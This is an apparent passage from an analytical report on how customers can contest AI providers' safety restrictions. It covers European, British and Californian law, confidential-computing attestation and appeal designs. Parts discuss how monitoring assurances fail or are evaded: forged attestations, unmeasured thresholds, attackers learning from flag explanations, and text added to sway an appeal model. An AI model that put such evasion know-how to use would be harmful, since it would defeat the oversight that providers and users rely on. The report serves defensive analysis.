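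The governments settled their position on 21 October, as the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced. According to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, they cannot start negotiating with the European Parliament until it has its own position. The Parliament's industry and civil liberties committees share responsibility for the file. On 7 December, the Swedish employers' federation, Svenskt Näringsliv, reported in *Digital Omnibus* that the Parliament had paused its talks because of divisions within its largest group, the centre-right EPP. National leaders had wanted a deal by the end of 2026, which now looks very unlikely. The existing Article 22 applies until there is a deal.

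The less noticed changes to access requests could do more harm to people contesting a restriction. The Court of Justice held in 2023 that a patient could demand a copy of his dental records even though he wanted them for a possible claim against the dentist. Under the Council of the EU's June draft, a company could charge for or refuse an access request if it had reasonable grounds to believe that the person was abusing the right for purposes other than protecting their data. The draft's examples involve bad faith, such as offering to withdraw a request in return for a benefit. But a provider might also claim abuse when a banned user requests evidence for an appeal. Turki (2026), in *Geplante Änderungen der DSGVO*, reports on a European Trade Union Institute study that found the Omnibus would weaken employees' data rights, and notes that Uber drivers had used access requests to defend theirs.

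The governments did resist one change that would have affected end users. The Commission wanted to narrow the definition of personal data, which might have put coded identifiers outside the GDPR more often. White reports that the governments kept the existing definition.

### The Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) covers online services that carry or store other people's content. Unlike the GDPR, it protects businesses as well as individuals.

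Article 17 applies to *hosting services*, which store information at a user's request. If a hosting service suspends an account because of illegal content or a breach of its terms, it must give the user a clear and specific statement of reasons. The statement must include the facts behind the decision, the rule applied, any use of automated tools, and the ways to challenge the decision. OpenAI says only that it "may" provide reasons, but it must provide them where Article 17 applies.

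Articles 20 and 21 apply to the smaller group of *online platforms*, which also distribute users' content to the public. A platform must accept complaints for free for at least six months after a decision. Qualified staff must supervise the outcome, and the platform may not leave it solely to software. A user who is still dissatisfied can go to a certified outside body, such as Appeals Centre Europe, but these bodies' rulings do not bind the platform. Small companies are exempt from the platform rules.

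Whether an AI service falls under these articles depends on the feature involved:

- Social networks are online platforms. Someone who lost an X account over a message to Grok, the chatbot built into X, should be able to use X's complaint procedure.
- ChatGPT has some public features. In OpenAI's *Trasparenza e moderazione dei contenuti*, the Italian edition of its moderation policy, the company describes a store for customised chatbots and a feed that can show users' content unless they opt out. Those features look like an online platform.
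- Saved private chats look more like hosting, because OpenAI stores them for the user but does not publish them. The user could then claim reasons under Article 17, but not the complaint procedure or outside settlement.
- An API with zero data retention (ZDR) probably does not count as hosting, because the provider does not store the customer's content.
- Private WhatsApp messages fall outside the platform rules. WhatsApp's Channels, which broadcast to the public, fall within them.

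ChatGPT's search function may also subject OpenAI to the DSA's special rules for very large search engines. Those rules concern risk assessments and audits and do not give a banned user a right to complain.

By choosing ZDR to protect its research, the laboratory probably gives up the one European right to reasons that a business could have claimed. Private Safety Processing does keep some of the laboratory's conversations, but it keeps them in the laboratory's own storage and for OpenAI's purposes, so it is hard to describe this as hosting at the laboratory's request.

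Where the DSA does apply, monitoring that staff cannot inspect causes fewer problems than one might expect, because most platform decisions concern public posts, which staff can read. A conflict arises when a platform bans someone over private content. Article 17 requires the reasons to be as precise as is reasonably possible in the circumstances, and a provider might argue that it has only a category and a severity to give. This defence is weak because the provider designed the signal and could have had the software send the account holder more detail.

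Article 20 requires staff to handle complaints diligently and to reverse a decision if the complaint gives sufficient grounds, but it does not expressly require them to read the content. An employee could meet these requirements using evidence from the user. Outside bodies would also need that evidence. A provider unable to supply the content would presumably lose by default, as platforms have at Appeals Centre Europe, and could then ignore the ruling.

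### Workers and sellers on platforms

The Platform Work Directive gives people who work through an app, such as couriers and drivers, stronger protection than any of these laws. It covers the self-employed as well as employees. EU countries had to write it into national law by 2 December 2026. In a country that has missed the deadline, a courier generally cannot rely on the directive itself against a private company.

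Under the directive, a human must take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. The platform must give the worker written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect. The worker can discuss the decision with a contact person and ask for a review, and the platform then has two weeks to give a precise and properly substantiated reply. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it, or offer compensation if it cannot be corrected.

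An employee who saw only a safety signal could sign the suspension letter but could not substantiate it. The platform would have to get the conversation from the worker or base the decision on something else. The directive also prohibits platforms from using automated systems to process personal data about workers' private conversations, including those with colleagues and union representatives. This ban applies to the processing whether or not a manager can read the results, so encryption would not avoid it.

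The directive binds the delivery company, not the provider of its AI tools. Suppose a delivery company builds its dispatch app on OpenAI's model, and OpenAI blocks a courier's safety identifier. If the app stops working for that courier, the effect may be the same as a suspension, although nobody at the delivery company decided anything. The courier could argue that the company must fix the problem. OpenAI would have no duty under the directive to give reasons, because it is not the courier's labour platform.

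The Platform-to-Business Regulation, in force since 2020, protects businesses that sell to consumers through an online marketplace, app store or similar service. A platform that suspends a business must state its reasons and refer to specific facts by the time the suspension takes effect. It must normally give 30 days' notice before ending the service completely. It must also let the business clarify the facts through a complaint procedure.

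These rights are close to what the laboratory needs, but it sells nothing to consumers through the provider. A developer who sold a customised chatbot through a provider's store might qualify. The provider could meet its duty to state facts if alerts identified the offending requests, but not if they gave only a category.

The Commission proposed to repeal the regulation as part of the Digital Omnibus because it believed newer laws had made it redundant. The proposal would still have kept the rules on reasons and internal complaints until the end of 2032. The Council of the EU's June draft appears to keep those rules without an end date but delete others, including those on mediation. Sellers would keep their right to reasons for several years under either version.

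### Britain and California

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22, which covered automated decisions, with provisions that have applied since February 2026. Companies may now take significant decisions automatically on most legal grounds, unless the decisions use sensitive data. They must tell the person affected about the decision and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest it.

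The Act defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement". It does not specify how much a reviewer must see, although ministers can make regulations on this. A British court could follow the Amsterdam judges, or could find it enough that a reviewer considered the signal together with the account's history.

The Act created a list of *recognised legitimate interests*, which companies can use as a ground for processing data without weighing their interests against the person's. Preventing crime is on the list, so a provider might rely on it for safety monitoring. But a company that relies on this ground may not take a significant decision solely by automated means, so a provider that wanted to ban people automatically would have to justify its monitoring on another ground.

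California's privacy regulator has written the most precise test of human involvement. From 1 January 2027, its rules will apply to technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the software's output, analyse it alongside any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. An employee who sees only a category and a severity could meet the first and third requirements. Meeting the second would depend on whether a conversation the company does not let the employee read still counts as relevant information, and it is hard to see why it would not.

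The Californian test will seldom apply to account bans, however. The rules protect California residents and cover decisions about jobs, pay, credit, housing, education and healthcare, but not access to an AI model. They could apply after a flag reaches an employer. If a Californian biotechnology company automatically dismissed a researcher because of an alert from Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, it would have to give the researcher notice and, depending on the circumstances, a way to opt out or appeal to a human. The company could comply because the customer's own staff can read the flagged exchange.

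### The laboratory and the people behind it

If the virology laboratory is a company in the EU, it has no claim under the GDPR or the Platform Work Directive. The DSA probably does not cover its API access, and it does not sell through a marketplace. It is left with ordinary contract law, under which its position depends largely on terms the provider wrote. A bank that buys millions of dollars' worth of access can negotiate notice periods and a named contact, but a ten-person laboratory will usually have to accept the standard terms.

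The laboratory's researchers have rights that the laboratory lacks, but these are poorly suited to decisions about a shared account. If the provider blocks a doctoral student's safety identifier, the student can argue that the decision concerned them personally. If the provider shuts down the laboratory's whole account, the student suffers the same loss, but the provider can reply that its decision was about a company. The provider might therefore have fewer legal duties when it locks out twenty researchers than when it locks out one.

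End users also need to know that they were the subject of a decision. A patient whose hospital chatbot stops responding may assume it is broken, so the right to an explanation is of little use unless the hospital passes the alert on.

The table assumes that the provider's staff cannot read the flagged content and that the law applies to the decision.

| Duty | Who benefits | Can the provider comply without staff access? |
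|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22: allow human intervention and a challenge after a permitted automated decision | Individuals whom the decision significantly affects | Yes, if the person supplies the conversation or there is other substantial evidence; probably not from the safety signal alone |
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h): explain the logic of the decision | The same individuals | Yes, if the software sends them a specific and accurate explanation |
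| DSA, Article 17: give reasons for a restriction | Individuals and businesses using a hosting service | Yes, if the software identifies the conduct; a category and severity are probably too vague |
| DSA, Article 20: do not decide complaints solely by automated means | Individuals and businesses using an online platform | Yes for public posts; for private content, staff need evidence from the user |
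| DSA, Article 21: take part in outside dispute settlement | The same platform users | Yes, but the outside body also needs the content, and its ruling is not binding |
| Platform Work Directive: have a human decide on a suspension, and substantiate it on request | People working through a platform | Not from a safety signal alone; monitoring private conversations is prohibited in any case |
| Platform-to-Business Regulation: state specific facts and hear complaints | Businesses selling to consumers through an intermediary | Yes, if the alert identifies the requests |
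| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025: inform the person and allow human intervention and a challenge | Individuals whom the decision significantly affects | As for GDPR Article 22, though British courts have yet to settle what a reviewer must see |
| California's rules on automated decisions: give notice and, in many cases, an opt-out or human appeal | California residents, for listed decisions such as employment and credit | Rarely applies to the provider; an employer that can read the flagged content can comply |

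## What confidential computing attestation proves

A provider can meet several of those duties without opening a conversation, but only if its monitoring software does what the company describes. The laboratory can't inspect the provider's servers, and a contract doesn't show which program they run. *Confidential computing*, which OpenAI uses for Private Inference, combines trusted execution environments (TEEs) with attestation and is meant to provide some of the missing evidence.

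### How a chip signs for its software

In a trusted execution environment (TEE), the processor encrypts the protected memory with a key it never releases, so an operator who copies that memory gets only scrambled data. A classifier inside the TEE can still work on the unencrypted data.

The laboratory also needs to know which program is running in isolation, because even an isolated program could be written to send conversations to the provider's staff. Attestation identifies the program using two cryptographic tools. A *hash* is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. Changing a single letter of the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody can in practice construct another file with the same hash. A *digital signature* is a code that only the holder of a private key can produce, but that anyone with the matching public key can check.

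Suppose the laboratory's computer is about to send a conversation to an attested monitoring system.

1. When the TEE starts, the hardware hashes the software it loads. This hash is the *measurement*.
2. The software creates a pair of encryption keys. The private key stays inside the TEE.
3. The laboratory's computer sends a *nonce*, a random number that it has never used before.
4. The chip signs the measurement, the nonce and the TEE's public key together, using a signing key that its manufacturer has certified.
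5. The laboratory's computer checks that the signature is genuine, that the nonce is the one it sent and that the measurement matches the published one.
6. If all three checks succeed, it encrypts the conversation with the TEE's public key and sends it. Only the software in the TEE can decrypt it.

The signed statement can be written as:

*m* = Hash(software loaded into the TEE)

statement = (*m*, *n*, *K*), with signature Sign(*a*; *m*, *n*, *K*)

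Here *n* is the nonce, *K* is the TEE's public key and *a* is the chip's private signing key.

The nonce, a fresh number included in each statement, stops anyone from presenting an old statement as new. When the security firm Trail of Bits reviewed Meta's Private Processing, it found that the statements included no nonce from the user's phone, so an attacker could have reused a statement indefinitely. Meta has since fixed this.

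Including the public key prevents a different fraud. *OpenPcc* (2026), which presents an open design for running AI models confidentially, points out that an intruder could otherwise pass on a genuine statement, substitute their own key, and read everything the customer encrypted with it.

A large AI model runs mostly on graphics processors (GPUs), so both the GPU and the main processor have to attest. *OpenPcc* combines their two reports in one signed token. Its prototype uses a single GPU, and the paper does not settle how an attestation should describe a model spread across many GPUs, as the largest models are.

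The same checks can protect stored data. A customer can keep the decryption key for its conversations on its own server, which releases the key only to a TEE that passes the checks. A provider that moved the conversations to an ordinary machine would be unable to read them.

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such checks catch tampering. Its system lets the developer of an AI agent prove that a particular safety filter, or *guardrail*, ran before the agent replied. The signed statement contains the measurement and a hash of the user's input and the agent's response. The checks caught all ten attempts to change a line of the guardrail's code, all 100 changes to the statement and all 100 changes to the response. Running inside a TEE made the system about a third slower on average and required a server costing 19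 cents an hour instead of one cent. The delay in *OpenPcc* was smaller, with a median increase of about 7% in the time to the first word of an answer.

### Who does the checking

Engineers usually describe these exchanges with the vocabulary of RFC 9334, published by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. RFC 9334 itself is informational, so a company can offer attestation without following it. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, as the document is titled, define these main roles:

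| Role | Task | In the laboratory's case |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces the signed statement | The provider's server, with its TEE |
| Endorser | Vouches for the hardware | The chip maker |
| Reference Value Provider | Supplies the expected measurement | The provider, or an outsider who has rebuilt the software |
| Verifier | Checks the statement and issues a result | The laboratory's own software, or an outside service |
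| Relying Party | Acts on the result | The laboratory's computer, which sends or withholds the conversation |

If the provider runs the server, supplies the expected measurement and operates the verifier, a "passed" result comes from the same company the laboratory was trying to check. The laboratory gains much more from attestation if it runs the verifier itself and gets the expected measurement from an independent source.

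A bank has the resources to run these checks, but a patient using a hospital's chatbot does not. For consumers, an app would have to run them automatically, as WhatsApp does for Private Processing. The company that wrote the app would then have written the code that checks its own servers.

Birkholz and colleagues distinguish *trustworthiness*, a quality of a system, from *trust*, a choice someone makes about the system. The verifier can report that a server is running version 12 of the monitor, but the laboratory still has to decide whether to trust version 12.

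### From a hash to something the public can check

A measurement on its own is a meaningless string of characters. If the provider publishes the string and the server reports the same one, the laboratory knows that the server is running the program the provider intended, but not what that program does.

Outsiders can learn what a program does by reading its source code, the text that programmers write. But the server runs a *binary*, the machine-readable version built from the source. Two builds of the same source often differ in small ways, such as a recorded date, so their hashes differ. A *reproducible build* removes these differences, so anyone can build the published source and compare the resulting hash with the measurement. Without reproducible builds, the company could publish harmless source code and run something else. Trail of Bits rated their absence in Meta's system a high-severity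 problem, because changing a single instruction could be enough to add a hidden way in.

A provider could show researchers one version of its monitor and run another for a customer it disliked, with a valid measurement for each. A public *release log* exposes the second version to everyone if the provider must record every release in it, nobody can alter it unnoticed, and customers' computers reject any measurement missing from it.

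The Apple, Google and *OpenPcc* systems all use attestation to keep people's AI requests private, and none was designed to police its users. They differ in how much an outsider can check.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in June 2024, handles requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. Apple promised to put the measurements of all its code in a public log, and a device sends data only to servers whose measurements appear there. It also promised to publish every production binary and tools for researchers to run the software on a Mac, but only part of the source code. Experts can therefore examine the program the servers are running, but without the full source this is slow, and they can't rebuild the program to compare hashes.

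Google announced Private AI Compute in November 2025. Its servers attest, but *OpenPcc* found neither source code nor binaries available for inspection. Google has released a summary of an audit by NCC Group, a security company. Readers can learn what the auditors concluded, but they can't repeat the audit or tell whether the software has changed since.

*OpenPcc* is meant to go further than either, with public source, reproducible builds and a release log, on hardware that anyone can buy. Its comparison gives its own design full marks for reproducible builds, but its future work section says that the prototype starts from an ordinary Debian Linux image that others can't yet reproduce exactly, and that the release log does not exist. It describes building the whole system reproducibly as a problem nobody has solved at production scale. For now, outsiders can verify more about what Apple is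 running than about a running copy of OpenPcc, even though far more of OpenPcc's code is open.

Jin and colleagues require the guardrail to be open source, and acknowledge that this lets a dishonest developer practise getting past it. An attacker could do the same with a monitoring system's misuse classifier if it were published. A provider could reduce this risk by publishing the code that handles conversations but keeping secret the classifier's *weights*, the numbers learned in training that determine how it classifies a text. Researchers could then confirm that only a category and a severity leave the TEE, and that staff have no way in, but they could not test whether the classifier treats virologists fairly. Attestation is therefore better suited to proving that the provider keeps its privacy promise than to proving that its flags are reliable.

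### When every check passes and the ban is still wrong

Suppose the laboratory's provider accepts that risk and publishes everything, including the weights. Outsiders rebuild the monitor and get the same measurement, and the signed statement also covers the input and output. A researcher asks four questions about how a virus enters human cells, for an approved vaccine study. The classifier scores the exchange at 0.91, above the published threshold of 0.80, so the TEE sends out "biological, high severity", and the provider closes the account.

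The laboratory checks the statement and finds that the signature is genuine, the nonce is correct, the measurement matches the published one, and the input hash matches its own copy of the four questions. It can now rule out a secretly altered monitor or an invented flag. The laboratory is innocent, but the attestation cannot show whether the four questions deserved a score of 0.91, which is now the point in dispute.

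Jin and colleagues measured how often a guardrail can be wrong even when the proof that it ran is valid. Their guardrail, Llama Guard 3, had a precision of 0.59 for unsafe content, so 41 of every 100 messages it labelled unsafe were safe. Precision would be lower where misuse is rarer than in their test data. The guardrail also missed 46% of the unsafe messages. Jin and colleagues warn developers not to advertise proof that a guardrail ran as proof of safety.

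The attested software may also apply an unlawful rule. Colorado's benefits system, which included a question about begging, could have run in a TEE with a valid attestation. The signature would have shown that the state was running the program it had published, including the unlawful questions. That would at least have made it hard for the state to deny what the program did.

The trusted execution environment can process only the text it receives, and software outside it may choose that text. If that software leaves out questions that explain the rest, the classifier works as designed, but on a misleading selection. The input hash proves which questions the classifier received, but not that they were the whole conversation. A signed record of the full conversation could reveal the omission.

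The program that closes accounts usually runs on ordinary servers and acts only after the monitor has reported. An attested monitor could report "low severity" and an employee or another program could still impose a permanent ban. If the laboratory received its own signed copy of the finding, it could show that the provider had gone beyond what the monitor reported. The provider could also move the account program into a TEE and let it act only on signed findings. But the provider would still need another way to close accounts, for example over unpaid bills or a court order, and somebody could misuse it.

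### When the threshold or the weights are outside the measurement

In the first example, we assumed that the measurement covered everything that influenced the flag. Engineers often separate a program from its settings so they can change the settings without rebuilding it. The measurement may then cover the instruction "flag the conversation if the score exceeds the threshold" but not the threshold itself.

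Suppose the threshold is 0.90 on Monday. That night, after another customer's misuse makes the news, an employee lowers it to 0.60. On Tuesday, one of the laboratory's routine exchanges scores 0.72, and the provider suspends the account. The same exchange would have passed on Monday. But the measurement and the published source code are the same on both days, so a laboratory that compared the two days' attestation statements would conclude that nothing had changed.

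Changing the weights could have a larger effect, because new weights can alter every score, and the measurement does not always cover them. In Jin and colleagues' experiment, the measured program did not contain the model, Llama Guard 3. It sent each text to a copy run by OpenRouter, an outside company, and used the answer. The measurement covered the instruction to call OpenRouter, but it would have stayed the same if OpenRouter had replaced the model. Jin and colleagues leave it to the person checking the proof to decide whether to trust such services.

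*OpenPcc* has a related gap. It lists the checks that a customer's computer performs in the prototype, which include a hash of the server's firmware (the low-level software that starts the machine) but no hash of the model's weights. Apple, by contrast, gives its model files the same protection against tampering as its code.

A provider can close the gap by adding a hash of the weights, *w*, and the threshold, *t*, to what the chip signs:

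Sign(*a*; *m*, *w*, *t*, *n*, *K*)

The laboratory would then see that the statement had changed overnight. The hash of the weights would not reveal the weights, so the provider could keep them secret. Hashing alone would not hide the threshold, because anyone could hash every value from 0.00 to 1.00 and see which one matched. A provider that wanted to hide it would have to combine it with a secret random number before hashing. The laboratory would still need the provider or an auditor to explain what had changed and why.

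### Trusting the chip maker

The laboratory accepts a statement because a chip maker has certified the key that signed it. Anyone who steals such a key in the factory or extracts it from a chip can sign a statement for software that never ran in a TEE. Birkholz and colleagues therefore treat the manufacturing process as part of the system's security. Customers can do little to inspect that process, and chip makers keep most of their designs secret.

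Attestation offers less reassurance when the chip maker also runs the service. *OpenPcc* makes this criticism of Apple, which designs the chips in Private Cloud Compute, certifies them and operates the servers. Its text also criticizes Google's processors and certificates on these grounds, but its comparison table credits Google with separating the two roles. In OpenPcc's own design, Intel and NVIDIA vouch for the hardware, and a different company can run the model. That company would need a chip maker's help, a stolen key or a hardware flaw to forge an attestation.

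In October 2025, a team from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the security company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack on confidential computing products from Intel, AMD and NVIDIA that let them forge attestations with less than $1,000 of equipment. The attack requires physical access to the machine. Intel and AMD responded that their products are not designed to resist physical attacks of this kind, and NVIDIA also excludes sophisticated physical attacks from its confidential computing protections. In January 2026, researchers at the CISPA Helmholtz Center in Germany disclosed StackWarp, a flaw in AMD processors that someone in control of the host machine could exploit without physical access. AMD released patches.

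The need for physical access is less reassuring here than it would be against a remote hacker, because the laboratory wants protection from the provider's own staff, and the provider or its cloud company houses the machines. A large AI company would take a serious legal and commercial risk by forging attestations to read a customer's files, so a rogue employee or an intruder is the more likely danger.

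Apple tries to make physical attacks expensive and easy to detect. It takes high-resolution images of each server's components before sealing the server, and an outside observer monitors further checks at the data centre. Apple also hides users' identities from the system that distributes requests, so that an attacker who has broken into one server cannot steer a particular person's data to it. Hiding identities is hard to combine with tracing misuse to a customer.

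### What happens when the software changes

The measurement changes whenever the provider updates the measured software. Some updates fix security holes, and a customer's computer that rejected every unfamiliar measurement would soon lose access to the service. But accepting anything the provider had signed would also let through a worse classifier. A release log makes each change visible, but someone still has to examine the changes.

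Chip makers issue updates, and customers have to decide how strict to be with servers that have not installed them. OpenPcc's prototype accepts a server even if the attestation shows that its security status is out of date. This keeps the service running when a patch is late, but a customer who copied the rule could send confidential text to a machine with a known weakness.

Providers may also want to change a monitor within hours of discovering a new form of attack. Apple's rules allow quick releases, because Apple can log a new release immediately and then take up to 90 days to publish the binary. If OpenAI adopted that timetable for its monitoring, outsiders might not be able to examine the version that raised a flag until two months after the stored conversation had expired. The laboratory could then test that version only if it had kept its own copy of what its researchers wrote.

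## How a user can contest a restriction the provider cannot examine

Suppose the virology laboratory did nothing wrong. On 3 March, one of its doctoral students asked four questions about how a virus enters human cells, for an approved vaccine study. Two days later, the provider restricted the account because of the signal "biological, high severity". Before anyone can judge the laboratory's explanation, it has to find out which exchanges triggered the signal and show that the text it hands over is what the student wrote.

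### What the notice contains

A safety identifier can narrow the search. OpenAI's customer creates this code, usually by hashing a username, so only the customer can match it to a person. Customers can route OpenAI's warning and deactivation notices for an identifier to their own investigators or support staff. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), a dashboard added in June also shows customers the blocked requests for each identifier.

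If the laboratory has twenty researchers who each send 50 requests a day, it has 30,000 exchanges to search after 30 days. An identifier for each researcher reduces the search to 1,500. But OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends identifiers without requiring them, and a customer has to send them separately for each API. Because an identifier is only text that the sender attaches to a request, a thief with the laboratory's access key could also attach the doctoral student's code.

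OpenAI's alerts about AI agents that may have misread their instructions are more useful. Under zero data retention (ZDR), these alerts omit the reason for the flag, but OpenAI's *Retrieve a safety alert* shows that they include the request and response IDs. *Misalignment monitoring* tells customers to use the IDs to find the work in their own records, and warns that a flag does not establish that the user broke a policy. If misuse alerts carried the same IDs, the laboratory could find the four exchanges directly without OpenAI's staff learning anything about the virus.

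OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?* explains that when a request uses ZDR, the company cannot give a detailed account of what it detected, and the user cannot resume the chat. Other users can often read the findings and sometimes choose to continue. ZDR customers therefore learn less about what was detected in their own conversations, even though ZDR exists to keep those conversations from OpenAI, not from the customers.

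Notices can lack detail even where staff may read the content. In *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer describes appealing a warning and explaining the whole project. The reply did not identify the prompt, the rule or what to avoid in future. This is one person's account, but it suggests that giving employees access to the content would not by itself lead to better explanations.

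A virology laboratory told only that its use was "biological, high severity" can hardly deny that its work is biological. It can only reply that it does nothing dangerous, which a weapons programme would also say. If the laboratory had the four request IDs, it could name the student, produce the study's approval and point to published papers that address the same questions.

### Reasons that only the account holder receives

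The monitoring software could write these fuller reasons before it discards the text, and encrypt them so that only the account holder can decrypt them. They would include the request IDs, the rule, the classifier version and an explanation of what decided the outcome.

For the last item, the software could use a method that Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2017). A *counterfactual explanation* describes a small change to the facts that would have changed the result. For example, a bank might tell a rejected applicant that it would have granted the loan if their income had been £45,000 instead of £30,000. The applicant can understand this without knowing how the model works, can dispute the income figure and can see what to change next time.

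To find such an explanation, a computer looks for an altered input, *x*′, that makes this sum as small as possible:

λ(*f*(*x*′) − *y*′)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′)

Here *x* is the original input, *f* gives the model's score, *y*′ is the score that would have led to the other decision, and *d* measures how far the altered input is from the original. The first term favours changes that bring the score to *y*′, and the second favours small changes. The computer raises the weight λ until the score is close enough to *y*′.

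Counterfactual explanations can also expose a bad rule. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell tried them on a model that predicted law students' grades. For some black students, the counterfactual changed their race, which showed that the model was using race.

Unlike an income, a conversation can be changed in countless ways, and the smallest change that lowers the score may be a meaningless swap of two words. The monitoring software could instead test only the removal of whole requests. Four requests have only 14 smaller combinations, so it could run the classifier on all of them. Suppose the original score was 0.91 and the threshold 0.80. If removing the third request lowers the score to 0.62, while removing any other single request leaves it above 0.80, the laboratory knows which request to explain. With 30 requests there would be over a billion combinations, so the software would have to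 remove requests one or two at a time.

A true counterfactual can still be unhelpful. The classifier's score might also have stayed below the threshold if the student had mentioned the study's approval, and that omission is a much better clue to what went wrong than the wording of the third question. Several counterfactuals can be true at once, and a provider could choose the one least useful in an appeal. None of them shows that the classifier was right to give the third question so much weight.

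Explanations of flags also help attackers. Someone who learns that mentioning official approval prevents a flag will invent an approval. The provider could explain only flags that lead to a restriction, and limit how many explanations each customer receives. A determined group with many accounts would still learn something, and the provider has to weigh that risk against leaving honest laboratories to guess why they were restricted.

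### Showing the conversation to the provider

The simplest way for the laboratory to appeal is to give up some of its secrecy. It finds the four exchanges, removes any patient data belonging to its hospital partner, and sends the rest to the provider with the study protocol. An employee of the provider then compares the text with the flag and decides the appeal.

OpenAI allows for this in Private Safety Processing, but its general support instructions for blocked biology requests fit poorly because they ask for a redacted description without proprietary data. That description may leave out exactly what the employee needs. If the virus's name is redacted, a question about a vaccine strain can look the same as one about smallpox.

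The appeal exposes the material the laboratory most wanted to protect, although only four exchanges and not the whole account. The provider could reduce the loss of privacy by promising to use the text only for the appeal and to delete it afterwards. A law firm has a more serious problem, because under American law a client who voluntarily shows a privileged document to an outsider can lose the privilege.

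This appeal also depends on text supplied by the laboratory under suspicion. If the provider's employee has no other copy, the employee could not tell whether the laboratory had softened a question before sending it.

### Sending it to a second automated system

A customer that will not show the text to any person might let another program reread it. The laboratory would approve releasing its decryption key to a trusted execution environment (TEE) after checking the attestation, as it would for the original monitor. A slower, more capable model in the TEE would then read the flagged exchanges and the study protocol, and send out only a decision to uphold or lift the restriction.

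OpenAI does something similar before imposing a restriction. When a request looks risky, OpenAI may hold back the answer while it runs additional checks, then release the answer if the checks pass. An appeal would differ mainly by letting the customer add new information.

The loss of privacy is very small, and the record can be more reliable than one the laboratory sends in. Private Safety Processing stores encrypted copies, and if the encryption detects alterations, as modern schemes normally do, the second program could read those copies instead of the laboratory's version. The laboratory would have to appeal before the stored copies expire.

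A second program may make the same mistakes as the first. If it did as well as the human reviewer in the earlier invented example, clearing 90% of the 1,000 wrong flags, precision would again reach 48%. But suppose it learned from similar data and repeats the first program's errors in half of the wrong cases. It upholds all 500 of those flags and clears 90% of the other 500, so 550 innocent customers remain restricted and precision reaches only about 15%. Those 550 could include every virologist wrongly flagged for using the ordinary vocabulary of the field.

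A program is also easier to deceive than a person who can call the ethics committee to check that it approved the protocol, and a dishonest customer can add text to the new material to influence the model. A program could reasonably lift clearly mistaken restrictions within minutes, but the laboratory should be able to appeal a refusal to a person.

### Asking an independent adjudicator

An independent adjudicator promises both sides confidentiality. The laboratory shows the adjudicator the four exchanges and the protocol. The provider supplies the classifier's version and threshold, which it would not give to the laboratory. The adjudicator can question the student, consult a virologist and then report to the provider only whether the exchanges supported the flag.

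The adjudicator would be one more outsider reading the research, but the provider's staff would not see it. The adjudicator could visit the laboratory and read the text on its computers, so no copy leaves the building. This would also avoid storing many customers' secrets in one office, which would be a target for theft and court orders. Some customers would still need special arrangements. For example, a bank forbidden to show a client's file to OpenAI may not show it to a retired judge either, unless the law or the client permits it.

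Time and money limit this kind of appeal. Anthropic received 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026. If each took an hour, reviewing them would take about 440 full-time adjudicators. Far fewer appeals would involve content that staff cannot read, but each of those would probably take longer than an hour. An adjudicator would also be too slow for some restrictions. Under its cybersecurity checks, OpenAI invites customers to contact support if they need access back before a seven-day period ends, so a decision that took two weeks would come after that period was over.

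An adjudicator whom the provider chooses and pays has a reason to favor the provider, because the provider will appear in every case and the laboratory perhaps only once. Paying adjudicators from a fixed fund and assigning them at random from an agreed list would weaken that incentive.

### Letting the customer's staff decide

Anthropic already sends flags to the customer under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS). In an appeal, the laboratory's biosafety officer would compare the exchanges with the protocol and tell the provider that the flag was wrong. The officer knows the project, can speak to the student the same day and already has permission to see the data.

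The student's employer reads the exchanges, although nobody outside the laboratory does. A researcher who asked the model about a health problem or a complaint against a supervisor may mind this much more than having an anonymous reviewer at Anthropic read them. The officer should therefore see only the flagged exchanges and whatever is needed to understand them.

The provider also has to trust the officer, because an officer covering up misuse would also report that "we looked and found nothing wrong". The provider could require a named officer to sign the report and accept contractual penalties for a false one, or send a random sample of dismissed flags to an adjudicator. If the adjudicator reread one report in ten, a front company that dismissed 20 genuine flags would have an 88% chance of having at least one reread. In a ten-person laboratory, though, the biosafety officer may also head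 the project under suspicion.

### Proving that a record is genuine

A provider's employee or an adjudicator has to rely on the text the laboratory supplies, but anyone with access to an ordinary log can edit it. A researcher could easily change "more infectious" to "less infectious". A request ID shows that a request existed but not what it contained.

The provider can prevent this without keeping the text, by giving the customer a receipt for each exchange. The receipt rests on a *commitment*, a code that fixes a text without revealing it:

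*c* = Hash(*k*, *m*)

Here *m* is the question and the model's answer, and *k* is a long random number. The system would work as follows:

1. The provider's software processes the question, produces the answer and calculates *c*.
2. It signs a receipt containing *c*, the account, the time and a serial number.
3. It sends the receipt and *k* to the laboratory with the answer, and deletes *m* and *k*.
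4. In an appeal, the laboratory hands over *m*, *k* and the receipt. The provider recalculates the hash and checks its own signature.

If the text were edited, it would no longer match, and the random number stops an employee from identifying a short question by hashing likely guesses.

The software that answers a request already has the text in memory, so receipts would add little work. OpenAI's August preview of Private Safety Processing does not mention receipts.

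One signature can cover many exchanges through a *hash tree*. A computer hashes the commitments in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until a single value, the *root*, remains. In a toy version, the hash of two numbers *x* and *y* is the remainder when 3*x* + 5*y* is divided by 97, and the commitments to the student's four questions, A to D, are 12, 40, 7 and 63.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
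|---|---|---|
| Combine A and B | 3 × 12 + 5 × 40 = 236 | 42 |
| Combine C and D | 3 × 7 + 5 × 63 = 336 | 45 |
| Combine the two results | 3 × 42 + 5 × 45 = 351 | Root: 60 |

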